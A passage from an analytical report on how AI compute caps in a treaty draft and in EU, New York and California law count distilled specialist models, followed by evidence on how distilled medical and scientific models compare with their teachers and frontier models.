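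Qwen3-4B is too close to the cap for the formula to show whether it falls below it. The formula omits attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones. In a model of this shape, attention adds perhaps 15%, which would bring the total almost exactly to 10^24. A real cap would need an agreed method of measuring compute, and there isn't one yet. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, notes that published estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run, leaving out test runs and everything done to the model afterwards.

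### Four counts for one student

The larger MedPsy model is a good test case because Tether has published its chip-hours. An H100 chip performs at most 990 trillion operations per second at the usual precision, or about 3.6 × 10^18 in an hour. Real workloads run slower, so multiplying this hourly rate by the chip-hours gives an upper limit on the operations used.

**Post-training only.** The 100 chip-hours of imitation and 150 of reinforcement learning amount to at most 9 × 10^20 FLOP.

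The number of tokens gives a rough check. Tether's settings suggest that the student trained on its 10.2 million imitation examples three times. If each example was about 900 tokens long, the average length of the finished model's answers, imitation alone took about 7 × 10^20 FLOP. That is about twice what 100 chip-hours could supply even at full speed, so either the examples were shorter or the reported hours are rough. At the maximum of 4,096 tokens per example, imitation would have taken about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. The right order of magnitude is therefore 10^21 FLOP, about a thousandth of MIRI's cap and below the 10^22 at which its inspectors would get involved.

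**With the backbone.** Adding the original training of Qwen3-4B brings the total to about 9 × 10^23, nearly all of it Alibaba's work.

The teacher's 8,000 chip-hours of data generation add at most 2.9 × 10^22 FLOP. The true figure is probably much lower, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. If the teacher uses 22 billion parameters per token and wrote 10 million answers of 900 to 4,000 tokens, it performed only about 10^21 operations. Even with the maximum added, the total is about 9 × 10^23 FLOP.

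The teacher, Baichuan-M3, has 235 billion parameters, the same as Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model. If it was built on that model, or took a similar amount of compute to train, counting its training adds about 5 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the total close to 6 × 10^24.

| What the count includes | Estimated total | Passes at 10^24? | At 10^25? | At 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training only | About 10^21 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
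| With the backbone | 9 × 10^23 | Narrowly | Yes | Yes |
| With the teacher's writing | 9 × 10^23 | Narrowly | Yes | Yes |
| With the teacher's training | 6 × 10^24 | No | Yes | Yes |

Baichuan-M3 is below the 10^25 and 10^26 caps, so the passes at those caps are not evidence about learning from an above-cap teacher. If a law counts the teacher's training compute toward the student's total, every student of an above-cap teacher is also above the cap, however small the student is. The first premise would then be false by definition for specialists distilled from above-cap teachers, which matter most to the argument.

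Anyone who counts the teacher must also decide how far back to go. Qwen3's training text included trillions of tokens written by Alibaba's older Qwen2.5 models. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* does not give the size of those models. If the 72-billion-parameter version wrote just one trillion of the tokens, it used about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to push MedPsy over 10^24 on any count that includes the compute teachers use to write training text. A smaller version might have needed only a tenth as much.

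Qwen3 was trained on twice as many tokens as Qwen2.5, which implies that the older 72-billion-parameter model was trained on about 18 trillion tokens, using about 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding that run would bring MedPsy's total to about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so counting one more generation of models could also change whether MedPsy falls below a cap of 10^25.

### What treaties and laws count

Of the texts below, only the treaty draft would ban anything. The European and American laws use compute to determine which developers have extra duties, such as publishing safety plans or reporting incidents, but they still show how legislators have handled distillation.

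#### The treaty drafts

The sister draft to MIRI's agreement, published on the If Anyone Builds It website, defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", and lists pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as examples. Data generation appears only in a separate definition of the methods used to create frontier models, which matters for controls on research. On a plain reading, the student's total therefore excludes the compute used to train the teacher and to generate its outputs. The draft counts low-precision operations in full, so developers cannot lower their totals by using less precise numbers.

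On-policy distillation is harder to classify. The teacher scores the student's attempts during training, so an inspector could reasonably count the teacher's compute as part of the run. A teacher that uses 22 billion parameters per token needs about 44 billion operations to score one token, while training a 4-billion-parameter student on that token takes about 24 billion. If the same teacher wrote its answers before training began, its compute might not be counted.

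MedPsy's backbone already exists, so under the draft's rule for older models only its post-training would count, which would use about 1% of the 10^23 FLOP that MIRI allows. A developer could also start from a larger backbone, such as the existing 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and train it on about 750 billion tokens before reaching the limit, though the larger runs would need approval. That is more than 25 times the text in MedPsy's imitation training, assuming the estimated 900 tokens per example. The 10^24 limit would mainly constrain developers who wanted to build specialists on a new backbone.

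#### The European Union

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use two training compute thresholds. A model that generates language and was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP normally counts as general-purpose, which brings duties such as keeping documentation. Above 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and its provider must also assess and reduce that risk.

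The Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) point out in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that one of the Act's recitals includes "pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning" in the cumulative total. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission's instructions for estimating compute also include all three.

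According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law firm DLA Piper's blog Technology's Legal Edge, the guidelines require the provider of a distilled model to count the compute used to create the original model. The same applies to quantised models, whose weights are stored less precisely to save space. A smaller version of a general-purpose model therefore remains general-purpose. Counting the original model's compute could put a model like Gemma 3 4B above 10^23 FLOP, since its own training took just under that amount but it learned from a teacher during pre-training.

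MedPsy fits this description less well because its weights come from one company's model and its medical answers from another's, so it is not simply a smaller version of Baichuan-M3. Whether it fits hardly matters for the lower threshold, since the backbone alone exceeds 10^23. It would matter at 10^25 if a similar student had a much larger teacher and the Commission applied the same approach there.

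A specialist can also fall outside the rules because it is narrow. For example, the Commission does not consider a model general-purpose if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP but can only transcribe speech. A medical model that can still write code and discuss history would have more trouble qualifying as narrow. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

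#### California and New York

New York's legislature wrote distillation into a compute threshold and later took it out. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally defined a "frontier model" as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model made by "knowledge distillation" from such a model. An early version of the bill, published by the New York State Senate, defined knowledge distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

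Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025. By then, according to JD Supra, the distillation clause applied only if the student's own compute cost exceeded $5 million. Few medical specialist models would have cost nearly that much. Even at $5 per chip-hour, Tether's whole project would have cost only about $150,000. The definition would also have been open to dispute. A student that equals its teacher only in medicine may not have "similar" capabilities, and on-policy distillation may not be supervised learning, since it trains the student on rewards for its own attempts.

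Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that amendments signed on 27 March 2026 removed the clause, along with the $100 million test. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the original article, and its new definitions do not mention distillation. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

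New York now defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Cooley says the frontier-model definition matches that of California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, nearly word for word. Both states therefore count the training of the student's base model and any post-training. Neither counts the teacher's training toward the student's total, and the New York law does not mention text that the teacher generates to train the student.

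New York's definition of a frontier developer appears not to cover a hospital that fine-tunes someone else's enormous model, even if the backbone's training compute is counted. The definition covers only a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that companies that only use other people's models or build applications on them are not covered. Cooley still advises anyone who retrains a frontier model to check whether they are covered.

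| Text | Backbone | Teacher's writing | Teacher's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty draft (If Anyone Builds It) | Only if trained after the treaty begins | No, unless done during the student's training | No |
| EU Act and guidelines | Yes | Yes | Yes for distilled versions of a larger model |
| New York, as signed in 2025 | Not clear for fine-tuned models | Not mentioned | Covered students of frontier models costing over $5 million |
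| New York, as amended, and California | Yes | Not mentioned | No |

### Should the student be charged for its teacher?

Pistillo and Villalobos argue for doing so because distillation lets developers reach a given capability with less compute. They describe a developer who trains an "incognito" teacher above the threshold, never releases it, and sells a student that falls below the threshold. If the authorities check only released models, the developer gets most of the benefit of the large model without any of the duties.

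Their first remedy is to cover the student whenever its teacher is above the threshold, much as New York's original bill did. This suits a law that depends on disclosure. It would add less to a ban, because training the undisclosed teacher would already be illegal, whether or not anyone sold it. Under MIRI's draft, the legal above-cap teachers would be those that existed beforehand and any the administrators had exempted. Covering the students of those teachers would mean letting a hospital use a large model while forbidding it to train a smaller and usually weaker one on the large model's answers. The rule would still help against students of teachers trained in secret or in countries outside the agreement.

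The second remedy is to lower the threshold for distilled models by the same factor by which distillation reduces compute. Pistillo and Villalobos put that factor at up to about ten, which would lower the US threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 and the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^24. The same adjustment would lower MIRI's cap to 10^23 for distilled models. If the backbone's training compute is counted, a student built on Qwen3-4B would be far over that limit, while one built on Gemma 3 4B would be just under it.

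The evidence for the tenfold figure is weak. The figure rests partly on examples of students about ten times smaller than their teachers, but a smaller student saves that much compute only if it performs as well as its teacher. MedPsy did not perform as well, closing 63% of the gap on closed-ended tests. Pistillo and Villalobos also present data in which the best distilled models needed 60% less compute than ordinary models with the same performance, a 2.5-fold saving, and they cite a student made with 50 times less compute. They acknowledge that such estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure savings.

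A larger teacher also doesn't reliably make a better student. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) tested distillation during pre-training, with every teacher and student trained on the same number of tokens. At 300 billion tokens, the student of a 3.8-billion-parameter teacher did better on downstream tasks than the student of an 8-billion-parameter teacher, although the larger teacher had taken about twice the compute to train. Students could also learn from teachers weaker than themselves. These were small general models, and the longer runs tried only one setting for how much the student relied on its teacher. Still, the results suggest that adding the teacher's training compute to the student's is a poor way to measure what the student learned.

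Counting only the student's own post-training has the opposite problem. To separate ordinary fine-tuning from disguised retraining, Pistillo and Villalobos would ignore fine-tuning until it reached 15% of the original training compute. They base this on a scaling law in which about 14% more compute lowers a model's prediction error by 2%, enough to be confident of a real improvement. MedPsy's post-training used about 0.1% of its backbone's training compute, yet it closed most of the gap to the teacher. The 15% rule may work for general ability, but it would leave out nearly all the training that makes a distilled specialist useful.

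Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose a compromise based on who did the work. A developer should count everything it spends on a project, including on creating data, training teachers and abandoned attempts. They object to DeepSeek's report that V3 cost less than $6 million because the figure left out R1, a model whose output helped to train V3. But a developer should not have to count open models and data that it got free from someone else. The compute used to produce them is often impossible to trace, and anyone can already use them.

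Tether would stay well below the cap under these principles. Qwen3 and Baichuan-M3 are open-weight models from other companies, so their training would not count toward Tether's total. The whole project's 30,000 chip-hours come to at most 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about a tenth of MIRI's cap. Generating the Genesis question collections might add a little, since they are Tether's own work.

If a single company had trained the backbone, the teacher and an identical student as one project, it would have to count nearly 6 × 10^24 FLOP and would exceed the cap. Casper and colleagues anticipate that a company could avoid this by openly releasing a half-finished model and then not counting the compute used to train it. They suggest still counting the compute for anything the same developer released within, for example, the previous six months, though a company could avoid that rule by waiting longer.

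A law that assigns duties to developers can reasonably consider what each developer contributed. A cap, however, is meant to limit which models exist, and two identical models are equally capable regardless of who supplied the compute. Casper and colleagues do not recommend their principles for any particular law. If a treaty adopted them anyway, a hospital could build a specialist well within a cap of 10^24 as long as someone else had already released a good backbone and a good teacher. The accounting would be less straightforward with a closed teacher, because the hospital would be buying its answers. Casper and colleagues would have the hospital estimate the compute behind those purchases, but they do not specify whether that includes a share of the teacher's training.

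## How strong distilled medical models are

Distilled medical models are usually better at medicine than the general models developers build them from. Some come close to their teachers on exam questions, and at least one beats its teacher at diagnosing rare diseases. There is little evidence that any of them matches the best general models of late 2026. In the broadest independent comparison, most specialists trailed the leading general models of late 2025. The argument's second premise is that a specialist keeps most of its teacher's usefulness, and whether that holds depends partly on which comparison people mean.

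### Three meanings of "strong"

A developer who calls a specialist strong could mean any of the following.

- It is better than its backbone. Medical training raised its scores, though perhaps from a low starting point.
- It is close to its teacher. It has closed most of the gap between the backbone and the teacher, as the second premise requires.
- It is close to the frontier. It does about as well as the best general models available, which in late 2026 include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

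A distilled model can be nearly as strong as its teacher and still be far behind the frontier, because teachers go out of date. Several specialist medical models were distilled from GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1, which came out in May 2024 and January 2025. A student that matched either one would still be well behind the models that doctors can use today.

The distance between a specialist model and the best general model is also the best guide to what a hospital would lose by relying on the specialist model. The formula for the share of the gap closed can measure this distance if the best general model replaces the teacher.

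### Specialists beside general models

*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models, including six medical specialists, on 30 sets of medical tasks. Some tasks have answers that a program can check, such as exam questions and dosage-style calculations. Others are open-ended, and language models grade the replies. Each model gets a "win rate", a weighted average of how often it does better than the others. On the checkable tasks, the best model scored 0.66 and one of the weakest scored 0.32, so differences of a few hundredths matter.

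| Specialist | Backbone | Backbone's win rate | Specialist's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 | 0.378 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 | 0.376 |
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 | 0.502 |
| Baichuan-M2 32B | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.500 | 0.552 |
| Baichuan-M3 235B | Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.603 | 0.598 |

Google's MedGemma 27B is better than Gemma 3, the general model it was built on, but still far from the frontier. The best general model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, had a win rate of 0.663. Medical training closed only about 20% of the gap between Gemma 3 and Gemini for MedGemma 27B, and about 17% for MedGemma 4B, which was also built on Gemma 3. Gemma 3 was distilled from a larger teacher model that Warner and colleagues did not test, so we can't tell from their results how close MedGemma came to that teacher.

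The choice of backbone can matter more than the medical training. Qwen3 4B Thinking, a general model about the size of MedGemma 4B, had a win rate of 0.489, well above MedGemma 4B and nearly level with MedGemma 27B. MedPsy adds medical training to a Qwen3 model of this kind, but the comparison did not include it. MedGemma 1.5 did no better than the original on Medmarks, which tests only text. Google presented MedGemma 1.5 mainly as an advance in reading medical images.

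Baichuan-M3, MedPsy's teacher, has no known outside teacher. Its developer, Baichuan, relied heavily on reinforcement learning for the previous version, M2. M3 did slightly worse than its backbone on the checkable tasks but better on the open-ended ones, with a win rate of 0.568 against 0.516. That put it third of 12 models, behind GPT-5.2 (0.639) and GPT-5.1 (0.624) and ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.500) and Gemini 3 Pro Preview (0.471). OpenAI's models may have had some advantage, since a small OpenAI model helped grade nearly all of the open-ended tasks. Still, Baichuan-M3 is the best evidence that a specialist can compete with leading general models at free-text medical work.

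These models' performance is weaker evidence about what a compute cap would allow. Baichuan-M3's backbone took nearly five times as much compute to train as MIRI's cap allows. The backbones of Baichuan-M2 (roughly 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP) and MedGemma 27B were also above the cap. Under MIRI's draft, developers could keep using these three backbones only because they already exist. MedGemma 4B's backbone is well below the cap, but the model had one of the lowest win rates.

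The newest closed model in the comparison, GPT-5.2, came out in December 2025, and general models have improved since. General models take the top three places in the *Healthcare & Medical Index* from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61 points, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 58 and GPT-6 Astra scores 52.

### OctoMed and its two teachers

OctoMed, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by Ossowski and colleagues, can be compared directly with its teachers on both text and images. DeepSeek-R1, which cannot read images, was the teacher for its 4.4 million text training examples, and GPT-4o was the teacher for its 3.7 million image examples.

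| Type of test | Backbone | OctoMed | Teacher | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text questions | 48.1 | 67.8 | 76.1 (DeepSeek-R1) | 71% |
| Reasoning about images | 37.2 | 50.4 | 58.1 (GPT-4o) | 63% |
| Classifying images | 30.5 | 67.3 | 54.0 (GPT-4o) | More than all of it |

OctoMed also beat MedGemma 27B on all three averages, although it is about a quarter of the size.

A student model can classify images better than its teacher because it also learns from expert labels. GPT-4o scored only 42% on a set of chest X-rays, but rejection sampling removed its wrong answers from the training data. The student, OctoMed, learned mostly from the cases that GPT-4o got right and scored 71% on new X-rays. This method requires a large stock of images that experts have already labelled, so the student's accuracy does not come from the teacher alone. Beating GPT-4o is also not enough for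 clinical use. OctoMed gave the wrong grade for about 45% of the photographs in a test of diabetic eye disease.

The 71% average for text combines very different results. On MedQA, the set of licensing-exam questions, OctoMed closed 93% of the gap to its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, scoring 90.8% against 93.2%. On MedXpertQA, a much harder test, it closed 49%, scoring 24.5% against 37.3%. A developer who reported only MedQA could truthfully say that the student nearly equals a teacher with almost a hundred times as many parameters.

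### RaDaR, a student that beats its teacher

Rare diseases are a hard test for specialist models because few doctors have seen any one of them and few records exist to train on. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes RaDaR, a 32-billion-parameter model that suggests possible diagnoses from a patient's notes. RaDaR starts from a model that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1, and its medical training used R1 as the teacher again.

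About 49,000 of the 154,000 training cases came from published case reports, and the rest were synthetic. For each disease, a program drew a list of symptoms from Orphanet, a rare-disease database, choosing common symptoms more often than uncommon ones. It then made some symptoms vaguer, swapped in a few from similar diseases and dropped others, to imitate the gaps and errors in real notes. GPT-4o turned each list into a patient's story without being given the disease's name, which kept the stories from all reading like textbook descriptions. It then received the name and corrected anything implausible.

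DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning for each case and suggested diagnoses. If the right disease was not among its top five, the researchers gave it the answer and had it reason again. Rejection sampling would have discarded these cases, from which the student has the most to learn. The researchers trained the student to imitate all the reasoning, then trained it on 14,250 pairs of its own attempts, each with one right and one wrong, to make the right one more likely.

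The main measure was how often a model's top five suggestions included the correct disease. On published cases cut off before any decisive test, RaDaR scored 42.5%, compared with 35.5% for DeepSeek-R1 and 38.4% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. On 211 patients' records from Peking Union Medical College Hospital, RaDaR scored 66.9%, DeepSeek-R1 61.8% and gpt-oss-120b 62.1%. RaDaR also scored highest on smaller sets of records from three other hospitals.

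The synthetic cases helped most with diseases that had no real cases in the training data, raising accuracy on them by 7.3 points in a smaller version of the model. A model trained only on synthetic cases scored 39.1%, about the same as the 37.6% for one trained only on real cases. Adding more synthetic cases per disease kept helping up to 30, the most the researchers tried.

Zhong (2025) found substantial limits to the performance of small reasoning models on rare diseases and advised hospitals to be cautious with them, though giving open models reference material improved their accuracy. RaDaR's results suggest that training on rare diseases can overcome some of the disadvantage of small size, but nearly 2,000 rare diseases are missing from its training data. Its accuracy on the Peking Union records fell from 66.9% to 35.1% when it received only a list of symptoms instead of the full notes.

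RaDaR is therefore better than its teacher at this task. Chen and colleagues compared it only with open models, none from late 2026, so we don't know how close it is to the frontier.

### The randomised trial with doctors

In January 2026 Chen and colleagues recruited 84 doctors from 28 hospitals and randomly assigned them to two groups. Each doctor diagnosed five real cases of rare disease from the Peking Union hospital, first unaided and then with internet search. One group could also use RaDaR in the second stage. Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor was in marked the answers and accepted a closely related diagnosis as correct.

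| | Internet only | Internet and RaDaR |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors who finished | 40 | 36 |
| Correct without help | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| Correct with help | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Minutes per case | 3.7 | 3.8 |

RaDaR raised accuracy by 21.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.2 to 31.7) and took almost no extra time. The interval excludes a small effect. The analysis omitted eight doctors who dropped out, but they are too few to explain the difference.

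RaDaR also made some doctors more confident in wrong answers. Doctors who used RaDaR reported high or very high confidence in 65.9% of their wrong answers, compared with 27.1% for doctors without it. That implies 60 confident mistakes in 180 cases with RaDaR and 39 in 200 without it, an increase from about 20% to 33% of cases, even though doctors with RaDaR made fewer mistakes overall. A confident mistake can be worse than an uncertain one if it stops a doctor from ordering another test.

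The trial is good evidence that a distilled specialist can help doctors, but little evidence of what doctors would lose under a training compute cap. The researchers told the internet-only group not to use any language model. Outside the trial, a doctor without RaDaR might well ask a general model, which could help as much or more. Testing that would require a third group of doctors with access to a current general model.

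Chen and colleagues also tested RaDaR on the past records of 113 patients who had seen doctors several times before anyone suspected the right disease. For each visit, RaDaR received the notes up to that point and listed up to ten possible diagnoses. It named the right disease before the doctors had recorded a suspicion of it in 61% of cases, at the same visit in 26%, and not at all in 13%. The average lead was 1.9 months. All the patients had a rare disease, so the study doesn't measure how often RaDaR would lead to needless tests for healthy people or people with common illnesses.

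### Recall, reasoning and clinical performance

Many medical test questions measure recall more than reasoning. Warner and colleagues say this of MultiMedQA, a widely used collection that includes MedQA, and add that leading models have largely mastered it. Distillation probably looks better on such tests than it should, because a student model trained on millions of worked answers will pick up many facts. This may be one reason OctoMed came much closer to its teacher on MedQA than on MedXpertQA.

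Some exam scores also depend on how a question is laid out. Warner and colleagues shuffled the order of the answer options and, on one test, compared versions with four and five options. Neither change should matter to someone who knows the answer, but scores often fell. The drops tended to be larger for small models, which include most specialists that fit under a low cap.

Kim and Yoon (2025) measured how well exam scores predict clinical performance, using 702 clinical evaluations of 85 language models from 168 studies. The rank correlation was 0.59, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly. Scores on different exams correlated much more strongly with one another. A specialist's exam results are therefore some indication of its clinical ability, but two models with similar exam scores could differ considerably in clinical performance. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Wang, Ma and colleagues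 checked 56 medical benchmarks against 46 criteria and found widespread problems, including a deep disconnect from clinical practice.

### Free-text advice

HealthBench should measure the quality of medical advice better than an exam does, but scores from different sources are hard to compare. In Tether's tests, Baichuan-M3 scored 77, MedPsy 74 and gpt-oss-120b 70. OpenAI reported 57.6 for gpt-oss-120b, and the 12-point difference is probably mostly because Tether used a different grading model. A lower score reported by OpenAI therefore wouldn't show that a model is worse than Baichuan-M3.

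OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the most recent results for a frontier model. It gives scores adjusted for length, because a longer reply has more chances to meet the criteria. On HealthBench, the adjustment subtracts about three points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter replies. A model that scored 60 with 4,000-character replies would therefore end up with about 48.

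| | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.5 | 31.5 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 33.1 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 36.6 | 64.7 |

Before the adjustment, GPT-6 Astra scored 56.9 on HealthBench, slightly less than OpenAI had reported for gpt-oss-120b a year earlier. Baichuan-M3 did better than gpt-oss-120b at these conversations in Tether's tests. If that difference is real, Baichuan-M3 may be as good as frontier models on this benchmark. However, OpenAI thinks the original HealthBench is close to the point where differences between top models are mostly noise, and recommends HealthBench Professional instead.

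HealthBench Professional tests models on tasks that clinicians bring to them. According to a summary on Wizwand, its designers chose the tasks from 15,079 candidates and deliberately favoured ones that OpenAI's recent models performed poorly on. In about a third of the tasks, doctors were trying to make the model fail. A version of GPT-5.4 for clinicians outscored answers that doctors wrote with unlimited time and web access. GPT-6 Astra scored 12.9 points higher than GPT-5.5 on this test, but only 1.8 points higher on the original HealthBench. A specialist could therefore match frontier models on the original HealthBench and still be far behind them on clinicians' harder requests.

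### Long records

Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* tests whether models can combine information from long, fragmented medical records of the kind that insurance and healthcare staff review. Such records may contain hundreds of pages from different hospitals, with repeated and conflicting entries. A reply passes only if it is complete and contradicts nothing in the record. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, passed 43.9% of the time, followed by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 41.7%. Most failures seem to be omissions, because the best score was 98.9% for accuracy alone but only 64.8% for completeness alone.

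Small models do better on easier tests of long documents. On LongHealth, where models find information in long invented patient files, Warner and colleagues found that models with fewer than 7 billion parameters averaged between 57% and 70%, and large open models about 87%. These averages include general models, so they reflect size more than medical training. If the pattern holds for real records, small specialists would do worst at a task that frontier models still fail more than half the time.

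### Are specialists tuned to the tests they report?

Sceptics can argue, with good evidence, that a specialist's scores overstate its ability because developers train it for those particular tests. OctoMed's training data includes questions from the training portions of MedQA, MedMCQA and HeadQA, and its developers report results on all three tests. When Ossowski and colleagues trained student models on only one type of question, each did best on tests of that type, and the researchers describe generalising to other types as still difficult. OctoMed closed an average of 76% of the gap to DeepSeek-R1 on the three tests with matching training sets and 57% on the two text tests without them, though those two may also be harder.

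Developers usually reply that they check for contamination, meaning test questions that leak into the training data. Ossowski and colleagues removed training questions that shared any run of 16 words or word fragments with a text test, and removed images that were identical to test images. They also repeated the training on two other backbone models, in case the first had already been trained on the tests, and found similar gains. These checks make simple memorisation less likely, but they would miss a reworded question or a resized copy of an image, and they don't rule out that the student model has learned the style of an exam.

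Results from outside the developer's own test collection better address the concern about benchmark tuning. RaDaR led DeepSeek-R1 by 7.0 points on held-out cases from the collection it had trained on and by 5.1 points on the Peking Union hospital's private records, so it kept most of its advantage. MedGemma's gains over Gemma 3 held on most of Warner and colleagues' independent tests. The doctors in the RaDaR trial diagnosed cases from real patients rather than answering benchmark questions. Benchmark tuning probably exaggerates how close specialists are to their teachers, but it does not fully explain their improvement over their backbones.

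### Tasks without good evidence

For several important tasks, there is no good evidence on whether specialists can stand in for the best general models.

A distilled specialist may well have an edge in reading medical images, since labelled scans can teach it things that a general model never learned, but someone would have to test it against a current model. OctoMed compared its model with GPT-4o, which is now far behind the frontier, and Medmarks doesn't include images.

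There is also little evidence on long consultations, in which a model must decide what to ask next, or on work inside a hospital's record system. Medmarks includes a few such tasks, but Warner and colleagues acknowledge that it consists mostly of single questions and does little to test safety or fairness. *BRIDGE* compares 107 models, including MedGemma and Baichuan-M2, on text from clinical practice, but the closed models it lists, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are well behind the current frontier. For long records and HealthBench Professional, there are recent scores for general models but apparently none for distilled specialists.

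Researchers know least about whether these models help patients do better. Chen and colleagues tested doctors on written cases, outside their normal work, and measured whether the doctors named the right disease. They did not follow any patients through treatment, and they say long-term studies are needed to find out whether RaDaR changes which tests patients get, where doctors refer them, or how their illnesses turn out.

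## How strong distilled scientific models are

A doctor usually wants an answer that other doctors already know how to reach, while a scientist often wants a result that nobody has yet. This makes the argument's second premise, that a specialist keeps most of its teacher's usefulness, harder to test in science than in medicine. The evidence differs across three kinds of work:

- questions with known answers, such as textbook problems or what the published literature reports
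- problems whose answers a program or an experiment can check, such as whether a proof is valid or which molecule a reaction produces
- open research, where scientists also have to choose the question and decide whether an answer is worth having

Distilled specialists do best on problems whose answers can be checked, and several now outperform their teacher models on them. Nobody appears to have tested one on the research calculations that frontier general models mastered in 2026.

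### Questions with known answers

Small general models already do well on textbook science. On *Physics* (2025), a benchmark of university-level problems, GPT-6 Astra scores 90.4% and Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, scores 88.5%. A laboratory that only wanted help with such problems would gain little from a specialist model.

As in medicine, models with similar exam scores can differ greatly in ability. In *FrontierMat*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared a general model with a materials specialist they had built from it. Both scored about 95% on MaScQA, a set of questions from a graduate entrance exam. On problems drawn from current research, the specialist scored 18.7 points higher.

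Questions about the research literature have known answers too, but a model must first find the right papers. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) retrieves papers and writes its answer from them, so it relies less on what the model has memorised. Distilling this kind of work has proved difficult. *O-Researcher* (2026) describes an open-weight model distilled from AI agents that search the web and write reports. Distillation lowered the model's citation accuracy from 44% to 29%, and reinforcement learning raised it only to 32%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research scored 81%. The test covered general web research, not science specifically.

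*Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) reports a test in which research agents had to find the 19 papers behind a published table of calcium-binding measurements. Edison QA3, an agent built for searching the literature, found 29.5% of them, and GPT-5.5 found 38.9%. The best agent, which was neither of these, missed about half. Edison QA3 may not be a distilled model, but specialising in literature search did not give it an advantage over GPT-5.5.

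### Two chemistry models

ether0 is a chemistry model with 24 billion parameters that answers with molecular structures. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, began by training it on 14,021 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. R1 was a poor chemist, with a success rate below 1% on many of the tasks. The researchers kept its wrong answers anyway, as long as the reasoning was relevant and the answer was a valid structure, because they mainly wanted to show the student how to reason at length and write molecules in the right format.

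ether0 learned most of its chemistry afterwards, through reinforcement learning on 640,730 problems based on laboratory results. For most tasks, a program could check the answer, for example by counting the atoms in a proposed molecule. The team trained seven copies of the model on different groups of tasks, trained a single model on the copies' correct answers, and then ran reinforcement learning again on all the tasks together.

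ether0 beat the general models of early 2025 on every task that required it to write a chemical structure. On multiple-choice questions it scored 50.1%, about level with the 52.2% of OpenAI's o1. It also needed little data, correctly predicting the products of 70% of test reactions after 46,000 examples, while an older program trained on nearly 480,000 reactions managed 64.1%. However, ether0 lost its base model's ability to hold a conversation, and it had no training in using software tools. Its results are good evidence for training with answer checkers, but weak evidence that a teacher's ability carries over to a student, because its teacher, R1, had so little ability to pass on.

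*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer test of distillation. It describes Resonance, a pair of Stanford models trained on 40,000 reactions from American patents to predict the main product of a reaction. The teacher was Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It was given the recorded product of each reaction and wrote out the reasoning that led to it. The Resonance models first learned to imitate this reasoning, then trained on their own attempts, which a program had marked right or wrong.

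| Correct products (%) | Backbone | After the teacher's traces | Finished student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resonance-8B | 1.2 | 31.0 | 42.8 |
| Resonance-27B | 26.3 | 79.0 | 79.6 |

Without seeing the products, Kimi K3 scored 57.4%, GPT-6 Astra 63.0% and Claude Opus 5 78.7%. The smaller student therefore closed 74% of the gap to its teacher, while the larger student, trained on the same traces, easily beat the teacher. The smaller model seems to be limited by its backbone rather than by the teaching.

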